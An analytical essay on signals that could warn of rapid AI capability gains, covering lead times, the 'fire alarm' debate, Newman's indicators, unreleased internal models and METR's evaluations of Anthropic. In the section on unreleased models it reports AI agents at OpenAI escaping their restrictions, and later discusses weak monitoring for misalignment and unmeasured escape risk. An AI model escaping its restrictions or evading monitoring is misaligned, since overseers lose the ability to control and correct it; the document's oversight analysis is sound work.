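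A long lead time doesn't help much if the signal misses most events or often raises false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability jumps six times in ten years and a monthly indicator gives an alarm before five of those jumps. If it also gives an alarm in 10% of the other 114 months, it will produce about 11 false alarms, and fewer than a third of its alarms will be right. A stricter cut-off might catch only three jumps but give false alarms in just 2% of the other months, and then more than half of its alarms would be right. A government should prefer the first version when deciding whether to ask a company questions, and the second when deciding whether to halt the company's research.

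### Lead times and publication delays

The leads and lags in this table are rough estimates, as are the delays marked "est." Leads and lags are measured from when a company first has a model with the new capability, released or not.

| Signal | Lead or lag against capability (est.) | Publication delay | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's machine sales | Lead of 15–30 months | About 2 weeks after the quarter | False alarm from stockpiling |
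| TSMC's revenue | Lead of 8–18 months | About 10 days after the month | False alarm from phone orders |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending | Lead of 6–18 months, but it may follow the unreleased model that prompted it | About 4 weeks after the quarter | Missing a jump that comes from better methods |
| Executives' forecasts | Lead of 6–18 months when they say "six months" | None | False alarm |
| A lab's records of how far AI speeds up its research | Lead of several months | 1–4 months so far, with redactions (est.) | Missing a jump because outsiders can't see the records |
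| Rental price of AI chips | Lag of weeks to months | Days (est.) | False alarm from a chip shortage |
| Tests of public models | Lag of weeks to months | Days to weeks (est.) | Missing unreleased models |
| AI company revenue | Lag of 1–6 months | 4–6 weeks after the quarter, for a listed company (est.) | Missing models that aren't for sale |
| Young people's hiring | Lag of a year or more | About 2 months (est.) | False alarm from a weak economy |
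| Productivity | Lag of years | About 5 weeks after the quarter | Missing nearly everything until late |

The earliest signals are also the least specific. Chip sales in 2023 showed that developers would soon have much more computing power, but not that OpenAI would use some of it to build reasoning models. Capital spending has grown quickly every year since 2024, so its growth has been little help in predicting when a particular advance would come.

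The rental price of chips responds faster and changes direction more often. Wiblin reports that H100 rental prices rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the chip dates from 2022 and the world's computing power was tripling each year. The most likely reason is that coding agents had become useful enough for demand to exceed supply. The price therefore quickly reflects demand for today's models, but it is only indirect evidence of what the next models will do.

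The speed-up that METR dates to October 2025 is a small test of these signals. Programmers such as Karpathy noticed a big improvement in December, and chip rental prices began to climb that month. Anthropic's revenue had jumped by early April. METR published its estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the speed-up began. None of these signals preceded the speed-up, though users noticed it well before it showed up in revenue or METR's estimate. Chip sales and capital spending were already rising, but they gave no sign that the pace was about to change.

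### Whether anyone will sound an alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argues that no signal will ever settle in time whether AGI is near. He cites a 1968 experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that people feared looking foolish more than they feared fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

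He gives several reasons why AGI will have no equivalent:

- Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he produced one.
- The best-informed people determine when a breakthrough comes. Anyone outside the leading project will think that more of the puzzle is missing than really is.
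- Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have, but tools improve. Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student could do in a week what had taken the whole field's best efforts five years earlier.
- Critics can explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mostly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

"There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" argues that early signs of advanced AI will always be open to dispute, so people who wait for agreement will wait until it is too late.

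Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi as examples because they were wrong, and he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was decades away. Without a count of both kinds of case, we can't tell how often experts are surprised. A commenter on the essay offered a better illustration, a process in which no warning is possible. If you roll a 20-sided die until it lands on 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the winning one. AI progress hasn't behaved that way so far, since forecasters have moved their dates decades closer as evidence came in.

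In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but disputes that alarms are usually what gets them to act. People often ignore real alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. Groups more often escape danger because evidence accumulates, people argue about it, and a few brave ones risk looking silly early. Grace doesn't rule out a decisive event, but thinks people should try to speed up this process. Objective measurements help, because a cautious person can point to them instead of defending a private hunch.

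Events in 2026 fit parts of both accounts. METR's estimate led several forecasters to change their dates, and employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the frontier*, a public call for international work to manage the speed of development. It had more than 1,350 signatures, according to Wiblin's notes. This happened without an agreed alarm, as Grace would expect. But the evidence is still arguable. METR reports that much of what it saw inside Anthropic had "multiple plausible interpretations", even to the researchers with the data.

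Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested asking researchers in advance what each of them would treat as an alarm, and how much warning it would give. Yudkowsky had tried something similar at a conference, where he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

### Newman's list of indicators

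Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, gave a much fuller answer in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025). He defines AGI as AI that can replace people, at reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. In his slow scenario, AI gets very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, but agents stay unreliable and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. In his fast scenario, AI speeds up AI research, breakthroughs arrive every year, and AGI is possible from about the end of 2028. The table applies eight of his indicators to the evidence as of late 2026.

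| Expected on the fast path | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving at mathematics and code | Met. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 40% to 94% in nine months |
| The gains spread to tasks without clear right answers | Partly. METR found weaker gains on work that needs judgement |
| AI handles messy tasks that depend on context | Partly. The best agent reached 41% on the Remote Labor Index, but none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee |
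| People trust agents with long tasks | Met in software |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Partly. A quarter of American workplaces use AI |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | Probably met, but late, by Claude Mythos Preview |
| Capital spending keeps multiplying | Met |
| One breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | Unclear. Wiblin credits this year's agents to more computing power and reinforcement learning |

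Newman wrote that in his fast scenario, many of these indicators should show major progress in 2025 and "more or less all of them" in 2026. Four have come true, one of them late, so the world looks closer to his fast scenario than to his slow one, though it doesn't fully match. Because he published the list early, he couldn't have chosen the indicators to fit the result, but people could easily disagree about whether something "consistently wows people".

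Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he left it off his list because people outside the labs might not be able to observe it. METR has made the first good estimate from outside the labs. Its estimate of a doubling doesn't settle whether his fast or slow scenario is right, because even the slow one has AI doubling the speed of researchers' work. But METR's figure is for the pace at which models improve, which is harder to double because it also depends on computing power. The estimate therefore favours the fast scenario more than the matching numbers suggest.

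### Models that never leave the company

A company can use a strong model for months without selling it. During that time, the model adds nothing to revenue and independent testers can't score it. The company also has no reason to lay anyone off if it has more research than its staff can do. If the company takes chips away from customers to run the model, its sales may slow while its research speeds up.

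Insiders at AI companies would know of early signals, but outsiders have to wait for them to be disclosed. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the situation on 15 July, covers an unreleased system, Model 2, that the company judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, that AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their restrictions in May, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July. They add that the public learned in August that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

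Such delays matter more as progress speeds up. METR's time horizon has been doubling every four months, so it grows by about 70% during a three-month delay. If the doubling time fell to two months, it would almost triple in that time.

Leaving out unreleased models can also change the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Companies can also get more out of the same model than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Although that figure is loose, an outsider testing the public version would underestimate what the company can do with the same model.

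### The test of autumn 2026

In October 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October.

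The companies' models also found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and the companies told the US government privately. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that officials then urged a faster switch to new encryption, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The findings remain unpublished, and Anthropic and OpenAI said in their *Joint statement* of 5 December that they had restricted access to them. Outsiders learned of the 3-SAT result within days or weeks, because a proof brings prestige and anyone can check it, but they may wait far longer for results that could help attackers.

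No economic series pointed to either result. Spending on chips and data centres was rising, as it had been for years. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, and employers were blaming fewer layoffs on AI than in May. Anyone who relied on the revenue and layoff figures would have expected less from AI that autumn.

Statements did somewhat better. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster. In late September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document describing the new model's tests). That month, Dario Amodei also called for the industry to slow down. It is hard to count these statements as warnings of what followed, because none mentioned 3-SAT and the company would have published them even if its models had found nothing in October. Executives had also made dramatic statements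 in many months when no famous hypothesis was disproved.

Published results were the best guide. An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry in May. In September the company published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* By early October, a careful reader could have concluded that unreleased models would probably settle another major problem by the end of the year.

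That reader still could not have predicted that a model would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most theorists believed the hypothesis, and if it had been true, no model could have refuted it, however capable. No signal of AI progress could have shown in advance that the hypothesis was false. The same is true of the cryptography results, because a model can find a weakness only if one exists. Outsiders can reasonably ask for warning that models are becoming able to make such discoveries, but not for a list of the discoveries in advance.

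### Measuring AI's share of AI research

According to Sarma and colleagues, the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is how much AI is accelerating AI research. They suggest that planners should abandon the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research or can complete several-week software projects on its own. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy this decade.

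A share of research is harder to interpret than it looks. If AI does a fraction *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed, then research as a whole speeds up by

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI does half of the research work (*s* = 50%), research can't get more than twice as fast, even if AI does its half instantly. If AI does 80% of the work 10 times as fast as people do (*s* = 80%, *k* = 10), research gets about 3.6 times as fast. The human part soon becomes the bottleneck, so automating the last fifth of the work speeds up research more than automating the first half.

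Asking staff how much AI helps them is easy but unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR asked the company for measures that would move earlier.

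How a company uses its computing power could be an early signal. A company could report how it divides its chips between serving customers, training models and running AI agents for its own research. If the share running research agents rose from 5% to 25% in a year, outsiders would know that the company was relying much more on its own models, regardless of its sales. These figures come from machine logs rather than opinions, so they would be fairly hard to misjudge. They could still cause false alarms, because a company might run thousands of agents that achieve very little.

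No company wants to be the first to publish such figures, but a law could make all of them report at once. A 2025 California law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but the public doesn't see them. To serve as a warning, a rule would also need to cover capability and set a short deadline that starts when staff begin using a model, not when customers do.

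### What METR's access revealed

Outside evaluators are the other way to see inside a company. METR's work in 2026 shows that what they can learn depends heavily on the terms of their access. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR judged the model roughly in line with the existing trend.

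In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers, who worked for METR, read the internal version of the report but saw no other data. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They concluded from examples left out of the public version that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither, but readers still can't see those examples.

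METR had much better access for its November assessment of research speed. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures for training compute, which made them confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

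Access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version that expressed less certainty. It gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

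Anthropic has set a threshold for research automation that is meant to give early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it by 15 July, though METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low. The review became public on 5 November, 113 days after that date. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in the August report, which makes it harder to compare warnings between reports.

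Even this evidence is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. The evidence that Anthropic redacted, including its analysis of what could slow research down, might help resolve this uncertainty. According to METR, Anthropic redacted it because the details could help rival developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and it will apply to almost any evidence good enough to serve as a warning.

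Evaluators' access is improving. METR describes a pilot it ran earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish. But access can't make up for the lack of agreed measurements. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so evaluators have no standard for verifying a company's safety.

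Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence without handing it to Anthropic's rivals or waiting for the company to decide what to release.
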